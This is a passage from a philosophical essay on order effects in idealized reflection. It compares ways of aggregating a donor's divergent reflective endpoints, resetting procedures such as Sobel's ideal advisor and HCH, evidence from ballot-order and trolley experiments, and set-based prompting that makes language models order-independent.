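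Tang and colleagues chose the ranking with the fewest disagreements, a method that also needs no agenda. For the donor's endpoints, it ranks the sanctuary first, the hospital second and the museum third, so its answer about what she should found differs from the Borda count's.

### Drawing an endpoint at random

The donor could also draw one ticket at random from 40 for X, 35 for Y and 25 for Z. This gives each option the same chance as reflecting once in a random order, so she would need the other runs only to learn what the chances are. Every order gets an equal chance, and she doesn't need a common scale.

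A lottery can be a fair way to choose between people who have equal claims to something they can't share. Yudkowsky jokes about using one to pick the arbitrary numbers that start an AI's random processes, which might affect the future of humanity. He would roll thirteen dice and then auction off the dice, and he sees little point in anyone fighting over the numbers. But the donor's endpoints are possible versions of one person, and at least two of them will never exist to be treated unfairly.

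Fairness is also a reason to accept the method, not the values it selects. If the donor draws Z, the draw gives her no evidence that museums matter more than hospitals, since she would have had as much reason to believe the opposite if she had drawn Y.

Carlsmith offers the donor a better reason to defer to the endpoint she draws. A person who knows little may think that nearly any of their idealized selves would create a better world than they would create without further reflection. A donor who thinks this has a reason to prefer whatever she draws to her present opinion, but still no reason to prefer it to the endpoints she did not draw. Yudkowsky takes a similar view of AI designs that lead to different endpoints, each best by its own standard. His response is "okay. Whatever," as long as people end up somewhere nice to live. Someone has to check that every endpoint in the hat meets this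 condition, because drawing one at random does not ensure it.

She also has to accept the first result. If she secretly prefers the museum and allows herself up to three draws, stopping when she likes the result, the museum's chances rise from 25% to 58%. Yudkowsky sees the same danger when programmers reject one design for extrapolating people's wishes and try another. He would allow them about three attempts, which he counts as 1.6 bits of influence over the future (2 to the power of 1.6 is about 3), and warns against going through sixteen. Drawing again every year would cause a different problem, since she might build half a sanctuary and then sell the land to pay for a museum.

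### Acting only where the endpoints agree

Acting only on agreement is the policy Yudkowsky proposed for humanity. He describes two reasons for caution besides spread, or unpredictability. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone wouldn't want a banana if they got one but would complain if they didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. At a short distance they would readily agree, at a medium distance they would first need a long education, and at a long distance they couldn't understand the wish.

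Under all three, an instruction to do something should lose force faster than a warning against doing something. In Yudkowsky's example, there is an 80% chance that humanity's distant future selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody can now understand. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

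The donor can adapt this rule to her own endpoints. Yudkowsky gives no thresholds, so suppose she takes an action only if at least 90% of her runs favor it, and refrains if at least 20% oppose it.

| Possible act | X (40%) | Y (35%) | Z (25%) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get treatment that will save her life | For | For | For | Do it |
| Found the hospital | For | For | No view | No guidance |
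| Found the sanctuary | For | No view | For | No guidance |
| Found the museum | No view | For | For | No guidance |
| Burn a collection of old paintings | No view | No view | Against | Don't |
| Spend the money on eating bricks | Against | Against | Against | Don't |

The rule protects the paintings even though they matter at only one endpoint, and it rules out the bricks. But it gives no guidance on which institution to found, which is the question she set out to answer.

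Under a stricter rule, where a single objection is enough to forbid an act, one eccentric run could rule out every act in the table. Suppose one order in a thousand ends at W, where she believes that all interference with the world is wrong, including medical treatment. The more orders she tried, the less the rule would allow her to do, because she would be more likely to reach W. A sample of 738 runs would miss W about half the time, but 5,000 runs would almost certainly reach it.

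With a threshold she can ignore W, but the result again depends on how arguments are counted. If someone split an argument in two and Z's share fell below 20%, the paintings would lose their protection. Yudkowsky does not intend a simple count, either. He writes that a strong and clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a muddled preference of 60%. To apply this to her endpoints, the donor would still need a common scale for comparing the strength of preferences across them.

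The difference between doing and refraining also depends partly on how someone describes the options. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines for reasons no human could follow. This self warns him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. The rule gives little weight to "Build the machines," because it is a positive instruction from a very distant self, but it gives much more weight to "Don't use the world for puppies," even though that comes from the same self and the same values.

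Yudkowsky has a partial answer, because he measures an instruction by how much of the future it leaves open. Requiring the machines would leave only a narrow range of futures, so it would take very strong agreement. But a warning against puppies excludes only a narrow range, so it could still override a wish that Carlsmith fully understands.

Later in the same paper, Yudkowsky stops treating these rules as part of the AI's starting design. He thinks they might suit a society that wanted to live under such an AI, but that people might never be able to improve on the programmers' original design if changing it also required "unrealistic unanimity". The donor could get stuck in the same way if her endpoints had to agree before she could replace the rule requiring their agreement.

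### Choosing a rule

The donor founds the sanctuary if she counts first choices, the hospital if she averages, and the museum if she uses pairwise voting with the museum held back. Asking her idealized selves which rule to use may not settle the matter. If each self ranks the rules by their results, their rankings of the rules will match their rankings of the institutions, and the majority preference will again be cyclic. Carlsmith points out more generally that averaging idealized selves, picking one at random or having them vote raises new questions of circularity and indeterminacy. Elsewhere he compares the difficulty to telling a group that disagrees about voting procedures to settle the disagreement by a vote using the best procedure.

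Even so, the donor's selves can agree that some procedures are bad. For example, a fourth option might be the same museum on a site that floods every spring, which each self ranks directly below the museum on dry ground. The donor first compares the hospital with the dry museum, and the hospital wins. The sanctuary then beats the hospital, and the flooded museum beats the sanctuary because Y and Z both rank it higher. She founds the flooded museum, although she would prefer the dry one at every endpoint.

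Averaging on a common scale can't lead to this result, because the dry museum scores higher in every row. A random draw can't either, because she would found whichever institution ranked first at the endpoint she drew. All three selves therefore have a reason to reject a series of pairwise votes, regardless of their views on museums.

Carlsmith replies that no plausible idealized self would want certain options, such as torturing cats or eating bricks. The donor can reject these without a common scale, agenda or lottery. But she still has to decide which selves are plausible, because a run like W can break almost any consensus, and she can exclude it only by judging that it went wrong.

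## Starting each line of thought from the same state

The donor's runs reached different conclusions because the considerations she heard early in a run affected how she judged later ones. She could prevent this by judging each consideration as if it were the first she had heard. She would start from some fixed state, hear one argument, and write down how strongly it supports each view. Then she would return to the fixed state, with no memory of the argument or the report, and hear the next one. At the end, someone would combine the reports. Returning to the fixed state could mean wiping her memory, or making copies of her and giving each copy one argument.

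In the example with A and B, the thinker who hears only A reports a strength of 3 for X, and the thinker who hears only B reports a strength of 4 for Y. Neither holds a view when the argument arrives, so the bonus of 2 for the current view never applies. Y has 4 points and X has 3 whichever report comes in first. In general, if r(s, c) is the support that a thinker in state s reports for a view after hearing only consideration c, the view's total is

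r(s, c₁) + r(s, c₂) + … + r(s, cₙ).

Every term has the same s, so no report depends on what came before it, and the order of addition makes no difference.

Starting each line of thought from the same state takes far fewer judgments than sampling orders. Ten considerations need ten reports, while 738 random runs through the same list would need 7,380 judgments. It also avoids one of the problems with counting. Splitting B into two parts of strength 2 reduced X's share of the random runs from a half to a third, but here the two parts still add up to 4.

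### Arguments that overlap or need each other

Adding the reports assumes that an argument has the same force by itself as alongside the others. This assumption fails for the two witnesses who had talked to each other. If two judges each hear one witness, both will report that the odds triple, and multiplying their reports gives a factor of 9 instead of the correct 4.

Repetition causes the same trouble. If the list includes A twice, X gets 6 points against 4 and wins. A thinker who starts afresh each time has no memory of the first copy, so they can't recognize the second as a repeat and ignore it.

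Other arguments have force only in combination. Suppose one argument shows that fish feel pain, and another shows that pain matters equally in any creature that feels it. Someone who starts out assuming that fish feel nothing, and not caring about animals' pain, will find no reason to stop eating fish in either argument alone. The separate effects add up to zero, although the same person might stop eating fish after hearing both arguments.

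The designers could ask some judges to consider arguments in pairs. Ten arguments have 45 pairs, which is manageable, but some arguments may only work in groups of three or more. Ten arguments have 1,023 possible groups of any size, and twenty have 1,048,575. A judge who considers a pair also has to hear one argument first, and attachment to that argument again makes the judge's report depend on the order.

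### Sobel's serial and amnesia versions

The philosopher David Sobel examined resetting in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), as part of his argument that some theories of well-being are unworkable. On these theories, what is good for a person is what they would want for themselves if they were fully informed. Rosati (1995) calls them "Ideal Advisor" accounts because the fully informed self advises the actual one.

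In Sobel's argument, the considerations are whole lives, and the advisor has to compare all the lives that a person could lead. According to *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a LessWrong post co-written by the user crazy88, the argument relies on two claims. The first is that some lives can be evaluated only by someone who has experienced them. The second is that experiencing one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias.

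In the serial version, the advisor lives the lives one after another and remembers them all. Suppose one life is a monk's and another a currency trader's. A novice who remembers forty years of trading is not living an ordinary novice's life. Whichever life comes second, memories of the first change it, so it is not the life the advisor was supposed to learn about. *Phenomenal Well-Being* (Campbell 2006) gives the example of someone whose possible lives all include 1963, where the news of President Kennedy's assassination would shock the advisor only the first time.

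The amnesia version wipes the advisor's memory after each life, so each life feels as it would to the person leading it, whatever its place in the sequence. It restores all the memories at the end. Campbell compares this to a series of dreams. The dreamer takes each dream for reality while it lasts, and on waking recalls it vividly and can tell it apart from waking life.

Sobel objects to this version because, as crazy88 explains, suddenly remembering a life may be very unlike living it, since the person remembering it now has a different evaluative perspective. When the memories return, the advisor would remember the monk's devotion together with the trader's contempt for such devotion, and might no longer be able to judge what the devotion was worth. Sobel also fears that the process could drive the advisor insane. The theory could require a sane advisor, but a mind that stayed sane through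 it might have too little in common with the original person to set a standard for that person's good.

The objection about perspective seems the stronger of the two, because it applies even to an advisor with perfect mental health. Amnesia prevents one life from influencing how the advisor experiences the next, but only until the advisor starts comparing them.

Sobel himself later used a form of resetting to defend idealization. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes a test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might cleanse the person's palate between flavors, keep the person equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that lingering toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same flavor. These precautions give the taster a more accurate idea of what eating each ice cream would be like. Sobel thinks subjectivists should care about informed desires in general for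 the same reason. The test works because toothpaste has nothing to do with the merits of vanilla, and because a spoonful of ice cream leaves the person's tastes much the same, which forty years in a monastery may not.

### Replies to Sobel

Campbell makes the amnesia version work by asking the advisor only how satisfying each life felt, which is an easier question than which life the advisor would want. The advisor compares two lives at a time and can relive them as often as necessary. A life gets two points for each comparison it wins, one if the advisor can't tell which life was better, and none if it loses. Suppose the advisor can't tell whether X or Y was better, or whether Y or Z was, but finds X clearly better than Z. Then X scores 3, Y scores 2 and Z scores 1.

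He expects different advisors to agree, since how satisfying a life felt is a fact about that life. This would also answer what Sobel calls the problem of too many voices. People change, so a theory has to say whether to idealize Susan as she was at five, at twenty or at fifty, and these selves might give conflicting advice. If they only have to report how satisfying each life felt, they should all agree.

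Campbell admits that nobody can fully appreciate a sadist's delight in causing suffering and a philanthropist's delight in relieving it at the same moment. But the same is true of the tastes of chocolate and strawberry ice cream, and people still compare them. He worries less than Sobel about the return of memory, because the advisor can always repeat the experience.

This is a good reply for questions about satisfaction. But Campbell notes that a person's most satisfying life might be that of a serial killer, and that most people's idealized selves would hopefully not want it for them. He gives no reason to expect agreement about what to want, which is a question a theory of value needs to answer. The monk and the trader could agree completely about how each life felt and still disagree about which was better.

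In his 2006 doctoral thesis, Anton Tupa denies that an advisor has to live a life to judge it. He thinks knowing facts about the life is enough, and doubts that knowing what something is like is evaluative in any important sense. If he is right, the advisor never has to choose between remembering and forgetting other lives. But the advisor would still learn the facts in some order, so this reply answers Sobel without removing order dependence.

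In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky describes the difficulty in the serial version as "an ordering effect" and questions whether the right judgment of a life is the one a person would make after living it. If he became addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a great idea, but he doesn't want an AI to treat that as a reason to give him any. He would rather have the future experiences judged by his present values.

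That deals well with heroin, but less well with changes that a person might later be right to welcome. Pettigrew's prospective parent expects to miss his friends less once he has a child, and his present values may be a poor guide to how good that change would be. Yudkowsky's approach has the present self judge every possible change, including changes that would have improved its judgment.

Yudkowsky also discusses Sobel's fear that an advisor who has known perfection would think the ordinary person better off dead. People typically feel a loss 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as a gain of the same size. With a factor of 2, an advisor who goes from a life of quality 10 to one of quality 6 feels a loss of 8, while an advisor who goes from quality 2 to quality 6 feels a gain of 4. This contrast is a clear case of carry-over, and few people would want to keep it. Yudkowsky would convert such reactions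 into judgments of the outcomes themselves, so that a life of quality 6 counts as a 6 whatever the advisor is used to.

Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, responds by giving up the idealized advisor. He quotes Sobel's remark that the limitations which full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value", and argues that theories of well-being should appeal to what people actually desire. This avoids the sequence of hypothetical lives, but people's actual desires still result from the order in which they happened to encounter considerations in their own lives. Idealizing subjectivists turned to reflection because they thought such desires could be mistaken.

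Crazy88's post proposes a different arrangement, based on an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It would simulate many versions of a person, each with a different history, and let a selection of them vote and trade as a parliament, instead of sending one advisor through many lives. No one has to forget anything, so the objections to amnesia don't apply. But no member has lived all the lives, and each may misjudge those they know only from others' reports. Crazy88 adds that if most of the possible lives would drive the person mad, choosing members at random could lead to "a vote by the mad". The simulated people might also have moral claims of their own.

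### HCH as a resetting procedure

HCH also uses copies, but they all start with the same memories and values and work too briefly to diverge. Each copy passes back an answer, and what it learns reaches other copies only through the questions and answers. Christiano (2018), in *Humans Consulting HCH*, considers this structure of copies consulting copies the best precisely specified model of "a human's enlightened judgment", though also "a pretty problematic model".

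Suppose that each copy works for an hour and consults ten others, and that there are seven levels of copies below the person at the top. Together they do about 11 million hours of thinking, or nearly 1,270 years, although nobody thinks for longer than an hour. Carlsmith's imagined thousand years of reflection would fit inside this structure, but the person at the top would receive the results as ten answers and have at most six minutes, on average, to spend on each.

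For example, Carlsmith's character with the expensive suit wants to know whether it is wrong to buy the suit instead of paying to save a distant child. He asks one copy whether it would be wrong to let a nearby child drown to save the suit, and the copy says yes. He asks another whether there is any morally relevant difference between the two cases. That copy consults two more. One says that distance alone doesn't matter, and the other says that it doesn't matter whether other people could also pay. The copy reports that there is no difference, and the man concludes that buying the suit is wrong.

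The conclusion depends on how he divided the question. If he had asked about the nearby child and about buying the suit, he would have concluded that the cases must differ somehow. His choice of questions has the same effect as the order of propositions in Gold and List's model.

He could put each of the three questions to a separate copy. The copies would tell him that letting the child drown is wrong, that the cases don't differ, and that buying the suit is fine. These answers conflict, and resetting has the real merit of letting him see this. In a single run, he would have inferred from the first two answers that buying the suit is wrong, and never noticed that he was disposed to think it fine. But he still has to give up one of the three answers, and asking the copies doesn't settle which.

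The order in which he asks the copies can also matter, because one answer may affect how he words the next question. If he has just heard that buying a suit is fine and that letting the child drown is wrong, he may ask what the difference is between the cases, instead of whether there is one. A copy asked that will look for a difference and may well find one, perhaps that no one else is there to save the drowning child. He could avoid this by writing out all his questions before reading any answers, but then he couldn't follow up on an answer that surprised him.

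Finally, he has to read the answers, say the reports on A and B, in some order. If he reads the report on A first and adopts X, the usual bonus keeps him at X when he reads the report on B, just as it would have without any copies. The same can happen to every copy who reads more than one answer. A program that simply added up the reports would not give X this bonus, but it would count overlapping arguments twice unless someone had specified how they overlap.

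The definition of HCH can leave the answer open. In a comment on Christiano's post, cousin_it points out that HCH is a fixed point of a process (a state the process leaves unchanged) and that there are probably many such points. For example, the suit owner might pass his question unchanged to a copy of himself and repeat the copy's answer. If every copy does the same, they could all answer "wrong" or all answer "not wrong", and either would be consistent. Limiting the number of levels removes the ambiguity, because the copies at the bottom have to answer without help. In this example, though, the whole structure would then just return the man's first reaction, more slowly than asking him directly.

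### Which attachments survive a reset

Resetting deletes only the attachments that form during reflection, so every copy still has the attachments that the person had at the start. Suppose the person met A at school, adopted X, and begins the procedure years later. Each copy starts with 3 + 2 = 5 points for X. The copy who hears B reports 4 points for Y, and X wins. If the procedure had reset the person to a state before school, Y would have won by 4 to 3.

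The procedure therefore treats all the considerations on the list alike but gives special standing to whatever influenced the person beforehand. One reason to start with the person as they are now is that the values in question are theirs. But that is a much weaker reason for letting the date of a school lesson determine whether X or Y wins. Starting from an earlier age creates another problem, because although Susan has fewer attachments at five than at fifty, at five she is too young to judge between total and average utility.

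Whether a deleted attachment was worth keeping depends on what it was an attachment to. Someone who believes X only because they heard the argument for it first would hardly offer that as a reason to believe it, so a procedure that ignores the order does them no wrong. But a person who reflects for years may also make friends, and one of them may nurse her through an illness. A copy of her from before they met could read a fair description of this friend and correctly report that other people are funnier and more reliable, but the copy would lack the attachment she formed during the friendship.

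The designers could add the history to the list, so that one of the copies learns that this friend sat up with her for three weeks. The copy would probably give that fact some weight, but it has never met the friend and can only estimate what the friend would mean to someone. An idealizing subjectivist who trusts the copy's estimate over the later woman's own has decided that loyalty acquired during reflection should count only as much as a newcomer would count it. Some people would accept that for moral principles but not for friends. The two are often hard to separate, though, as when someone's friendships have grown up around a cause.

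### Understanding that takes years

Resetting removes carry-over, which includes bias but also understanding that can't be learned in an hour and passed on in an answer. Suppose someone wants to know whether to devote their life to music. A fresh copy can listen to a late Beethoven quartet once and read what critics have written about it. Someone who has played chamber music for twenty years hears more in the quartet because those years changed how they listen, and they can't put all of that into a report.

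The copies could leave notes for one another. If fifty copies each studied music for an hour and wrote a summary, the next would start with far more information. But notes bring back some of the order dependence that the reset removed. If the early copies studied only Beethoven and wrote down their conclusions, later ones would approach jazz with Beethoven's standards in mind, and if the early notes were about jazz, the reverse might happen. The more the notes contain, the more the whole series resembles one long run. Notes limited to dates and titles would have very little influence on later copies, but they also wouldn't help them learn to appreciate the music.

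People who are hopeful about HCH expect that a large question can usually be broken into pieces small enough for a short-lived copy. This is clearly true for some questions. A thousand copies could check a thousand-line proof, one line each, and if every step is valid then so is the proof, even if none of them understands it. Judging a novel is different, because three hundred copies could read a page each and report that every page is well written without any of them knowing whether the ending makes sense.

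Carlsmith's novel that turns altruists into egoists would probably have no effect if each reader saw only one page. The altruist, who regards the book as brainwashing, would consider this an excellent reason to divide it up, but the egoist would object that none of the readers had read the whole book.

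## Presenting all considerations at once

A designer could give one thinker all the considerations at once. In the running example, the thinker weighs A and B together before forming a view, so attachment to an earlier view doesn't affect the result, and Y wins by 4 points to 3. The endpoint depends only on the starting state and which considerations are included, not on their order.

Someone who sees all the considerations at once can also notice things that short-lived copies miss, for example that the two witnesses have talked to each other or that the list repeats an argument. They can also combine arguments that have force only together, such as the two about fish and pain.

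Presenting considerations "at once" can mean three things. The designer might put all the considerations on one display, ask the thinker to withhold any verdict until they have gone through the whole list, or imagine a mind that can hold every consideration in thought at the same moment. In the first two cases, a person still takes in the considerations one after another.

### Ballots and other displays

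The order of names on a ballot affects the result, even though voters see every name at once, can read them in any order, can go back as often as they like, and make a single choice at the end. Daniel Ho and Kosuke Imai measured this effect in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment* (2008). Since 1975, California has used a randomly drawn alphabet to order the candidates for statewide offices, so the candidates at the top are no more popular on average than the others.

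In general elections from 1978 to 2002, being listed first on the ballot made a detectable difference only for minor-party candidates and in nonpartisan races, where it added about 3 percentage points. In primaries it helped all candidates. Major-party candidates generally gained 1 to 3 points, and minor-party candidates could double their share of the vote.

A candidate's position on the ballot seems to matter less when a party label gives voters another reason to choose. A thinker who knows far more than any voter might therefore be almost unaffected by the order of considerations. But even a small effect can decide a close question, and people are most likely to need idealized reflection for questions they find close.

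California also rotates the names. The candidate who heads the list in one district moves to the bottom in the next, and everyone else moves up one place. This is fair to the candidates because each heads roughly the same number of lists. It works like averaging over many runs of reflection in different orders, with voters in place of runs. But each voter still sees only one order, as would a person who reflected once using one version of the display. Printing the considerations around a circle would remove the top of the list, but the person would still have to look somewhere first.

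### What comparison changes

Even if the layout had no effect, people would judge some things differently when they saw them together. Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2018) showed this in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, At Least Do It Right* with two versions of the trolley problem. In Divert, a switch sends a boxcar away from three workers and toward one. In Drop, a switch opens a trapdoor and drops one person into the boxcar's path, which saves five. The first experiment randomly assigned 300 people to read Divert, Drop, or a version in which both emergencies happened at once and there was time to use only one switch.

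| What participants read | Would drop one to save five | Would divert to save three | Would do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop alone | 41% | Not an option | 59% |
| Divert alone | Not an option | 75.5% | 24.5% |
| Both together | 45% | 18% | 37% |

Far more participants were willing to divert than to drop when they saw only one case, but in the third group, which saw both, dropping was the most popular choice and diverting the least. Some of the fall in diverting was to be expected because this group had an extra option, but that option did not reduce the share who chose to drop.

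In a second experiment, Barak-Corren and colleagues got similar results whether they asked people what they would do or what they should do. They then told the participants who had seen both cases that their first choice was no longer available. Of the 62 who had chosen to do nothing, 37 chose to drop the one person and 20 to divert the boxcar. A third experiment asked how moral each act would be. People who saw only one case gave diverting an average rating of 6.0 out of 10 and dropping 5.0. People who compared the acts directly favored dropping, but only by 0.45 on a scale from −5 to 5.

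The doctrine of double effect supports diverting over dropping, since the death is a side effect in Divert and a means in Drop. But few people can state this doctrine, even when their judgments fit it. Barak-Corren and colleagues suggest that people who see both cases look for a principle they can put into words, such as saving the most lives or never causing harm. If so, showing both cases together favors considerations that are easy to state. That may correct a confusion, but it may also lead people to abandon a distinction that some philosophers have defended at length.

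Which options are shown together can also affect how people judge them. Barak-Corren and colleagues describe an earlier study in which participants rated pushing someone, diverting the trolley and doing nothing. Participants rated doing nothing lower when it led to five deaths and diverting led to four. They rated pushing lower when it led to one death and diverting led to two. In each case, having a death toll close to that of diverting lowered the option's rating.

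Comparison can also change which features of an option count. In another example from the same paper, one job pays $75,000 to everyone with similar qualifications, and another pays $85,000 to the person choosing and $95,000 to the others. People tend to prefer the equal salaries when they judge each offer alone and the higher salary when they see both. One explanation is the psychologist Christopher Hsee's evaluability hypothesis. People can't easily tell whether $85,000 is a good salary on its own, but they can easily see that it is less than $95,000. The extra $10,000 also becomes easy to see when the $75,000 offer is beside it.

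Presenting the cases together can give the opposite answer to resetting the thinker before each one. People who saw a single trolley case were like fresh copies of the thinker, and they separately favored diverting, while people who saw both cases favored dropping. Neither procedure presents the cases one after another, so a designer cannot settle the matter just by eliminating the sequence.

There is good reason to prefer the joint view in the jobs case, because the person who sees both offers knows everything that the person who sees one knows, and more. This reason is weaker in the trolley cases, because the joint version also changed the situation. Only in that version did saving the three mean leaving the five to die.

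The joint version also had an order, with Drop on the left, operated by switch A, and Divert on the right, operated by switch B. A modest preference for whichever option comes first, like the one on California's ballots, could not explain the 57-point fall in support for diverting. Such a preference is harder to rule out as an explanation for the 0.45 in the third experiment (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.87).

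Even when every consideration is displayed at once, the layout will still influence which ones people compare. A defender of joint display can reply that a complete display makes every comparison available, and so leaves the designer no choice about what to compare with what. But nobody can compare a thousand considerations at once, so people will compare a few at a time, most likely those that are close together.

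Writing for the Association of MBAs, Tsay, Barak-Corren and colleagues also claim that simultaneous choices are more consistent, and that consistent decisions are less likely to change with each new piece of information. That would help when someone discovers a consideration after the others have been presented. But the three experiments did not test whether new information changes these choices less, because nobody learned anything new about the cases after choosing. This kind of stability would also be hard to distinguish from attachment to the original choice.

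### Withholding the verdict

Another approach lets people take in the considerations one at a time but asks them not to judge until the end. This seems to prevent attachment, since a person who has reached no verdict has nothing to become attached to. A model by the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn, published in *Cognitive Psychology* in 1992, helps to assess this idea. *Belief Revision in Accounting* (2005), a review of studies that used the model, describes it as central to accounting research on order effects, because auditors collect evidence piece by piece and have to reach an opinion.

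This belief-adjustment model distinguishes two ways of responding. In the step-by-step mode, people revise their belief after every item. In the end-of-sequence mode, they give one judgment after the last item. The formula for the step-by-step mode is

Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ (s(xₖ) − R).

Here Sₖ is the strength of the belief after item k, on a scale from 0 to 1, and s(xₖ) is how strongly the person thinks item xₖ bears on it. R is a reference point and wₖ is a weight. When people judge whether each item counts for or against a claim, R is 0 and s(xₖ) runs from −1 to 1. In that case, wₖ is proportional to Sₖ₋₁ for an unfavorable item and to 1 − Sₖ₋₁ for a favorable one.

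These weights produce a contrast effect. As Ibrahim and Shehata explain in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, the stronger a belief is, the more negative information weakens it and the less positive information strengthens it. Suppose the constants of proportionality are 1, and a person who starts with a belief of 0.5 considers a favorable item of strength 0.4 and an unfavorable one of strength −0.4.

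| Order | After one item | After both items |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable, then unfavorable | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70 | 0.70 − 0.70 × 0.4 = 0.42 |
| Unfavorable, then favorable | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.30 | 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.4 = 0.58 |

The last item has the greater influence in both orders. The gap between the two results is 0.16, the product of the two strengths (0.4 × 0.4). With strengths of 0.6 and −0.6, the gap would be 0.36.

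The order of two favorable items doesn't matter, because each one multiplies the remaining doubt, 1 − S, by a fixed factor. Items of strength 0.4 and 0.2 reduce a doubt of 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.24, whichever comes first. The order of two unfavorable items doesn't matter either, for a similar reason. The model therefore predicts, as *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) reports, that order has no effect when all the evidence points the same way.

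*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) tested the model and found that later items counted more when the evidence was mixed. The effect was larger when the items were further apart in value, as the formula implies, and it persisted after training intended to help participants understand the task. Contrast therefore works against attachment, which favors whatever comes first. The two might roughly cancel in some people, but this isn't guaranteed.

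For the end-of-sequence mode, the formula contains only one adjustment:

Sₙ = S₀ + w (s(x₁, …, xₙ) − R).

The person forms an overall impression of all n items and uses it to revise the belief they started with. There are no intermediate beliefs for a later item to contrast with. But the person still has to form the overall impression s(x₁, …, xₙ) from items that arrived in some order, and Hogarth and Einhorn did not expect that order to be harmless. For mixed evidence, they predicted these effects:

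| Evidence | Judging after each item | Judging only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Short series of simple items | Later items count more | Earlier items count more |
| Short series of complex items | Later items count more | Later items count more |
| Long series | A pull toward earlier items | A pull toward earlier items |

When there are only a few simple items, waiting until the end to judge replaces one order effect with the opposite one. When the items are complex, people find it too hard to keep them all in mind until the end, so they revise their beliefs along the way without being asked. Reflection on values involves a very long series of complex items. The extra weight people give to earlier items in such a series may come partly from fatigue, which an idealized thinker would not suffer, but people may also become less sensitive to new evidence as they accumulate it.

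People can also change without giving a verdict. In Carlsmith's example, a novel turns altruists into egoists. Those who read it early would go through the remaining arguments and form their overall impression as egoists, even if nobody asked for their opinion along the way.

Withholding the verdict is still easy and probably worth doing. It keeps people from becoming attached to public commitments or written conclusions, without requiring them to forget anything. But it does little about the effects of what they have already read.

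### Language models that read a set

Researchers can use language models to test whether a mind could take in several items without any order. Most of these models are transformers, which interpret each word, or part of a word, by combining information from it and the words before it, a process called attention. They also use a record of each word's position. A prompt that shows four possible answers together therefore still presents them in an order, much as a ballot does. The model can use the first answer when it interprets the second, but not the reverse.

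In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by moving the correct answer among four positions on a large set of multiple-choice questions. When the models answered directly, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions was 15.3 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Asking DeepSeek-V4 to think step by step reduced its gap from 8.1 points to 1.5. Li and colleagues describe models that reason at length before answering as nearly immune to the effect.

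This is more encouraging than the experiment in which spending extra time on the trolley cases did not detectably reduce order effects among philosophers. But these questions have correct answers, and a model that reasons well will tend to find the correct answer wherever it appears. Questions of value may have nothing comparable to make different runs agree.

McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024), in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, instead removed the order from part of the prompt. Their method, set-based prompting, changes how a model reads a group of items, such as possible answers. Every item starts at the same position number, so none is recorded as coming before another. The model also processes each item without information from the others, but it can use information from every item when it processes the text after the group.

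Shuffling the items leaves the model's output unchanged. Attention adds up contributions from different words, and the order of addition doesn't change the total. The order of the items could affect the sum only through the position numbers or the rule for which words can attend to which, and neither now depends on that order. Labeling the items with numbers brings an order back, because the numbers imply one.

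Set-based prompting usually reduced accuracy only modestly. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, all but one model's accuracy stayed within the range produced by the original and reversed orders. On a harder set, McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested some of the models with all 24 orders of four answers. The Llama 2 models did at least as well with set-based prompting as in the middle half of those orders, while Llama 3 did about as badly as in its worst order.

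They suggest three reasons for the loss: the model does less computation, it has less information about each item because the items cannot use one another, and its training included no prompts of this kind. The last can be addressed by finetuning. In *Order Independence With Finetuning*, Brown and McIlroy (2025) trained two versions of a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on such prompts, rewarding them for rating the correct answer above every wrong one by a certain margin. On CommonsenseQA, which was not part of this training, both models then answered more questions correctly than before, even when the earlier count included every question they had got right in at least one of two orders. Training them only to give the correct answer a high probability reduced accuracy.

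Decision models receive a question and a list of options and return a probability for each option in a single pass. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of them and counted an answer as reliable only if the model got it right in every order tried. By this standard, OpenAI's Decisions API kept 97.8% of its average accuracy with four options but only 44.2% with 151. Errors also accumulated over a series of decisions. The model that had been most robust in the earlier tests kept only 53.8% of its average success rate by the fifth step of a web task.

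Liu and colleagues then compared eight remedies on a small model of their own. The best was tree attention, which, like set-based prompting, treats the options as parallel branches that share the same question. It removed the order sensitivity, lowering average accuracy by 1.1 percentage points when they applied it to a model trained without it and not at all when they used it in training. Another method, which processes each option without access to the question or the other options, also removed the order sensitivity but lowered accuracy much more.

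The person at the top of HCH has to read the copies' answers in some order. These models avoid that problem because the last part of a set-based prompt can draw on every item together. But the model still processes each item in isolation, as HCH's copies do. It interprets the argument that fish feel pain separately from the argument that pain matters equally in any creature, and can combine the two only afterwards. The small loss in accuracy suggests that multiple-choice questions rarely require interpreting one item in light of another, but comparing two ways of life might.

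A system can also become order independent by first putting its inputs into a standard order. *IJev* (2026) describes another method for decision models, and its proof of order independence assumes that prompts have already been sorted this way. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) concludes that a transformer cannot learn to restore a standard order from a shuffled sequence and a description of the shuffle, but an ordinary sorting program can do this easily.

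Sorting the considerations gives the same endpoint whatever order they arrive in, but only because it always imposes one order. If the program sorts alphabetically, A always comes before B, attachment takes effect, and every run ends at X. Renaming the considerations so that B sorts first would make every run end at Y. A designer who checked only whether shuffling the inputs changed the output would not discover this.

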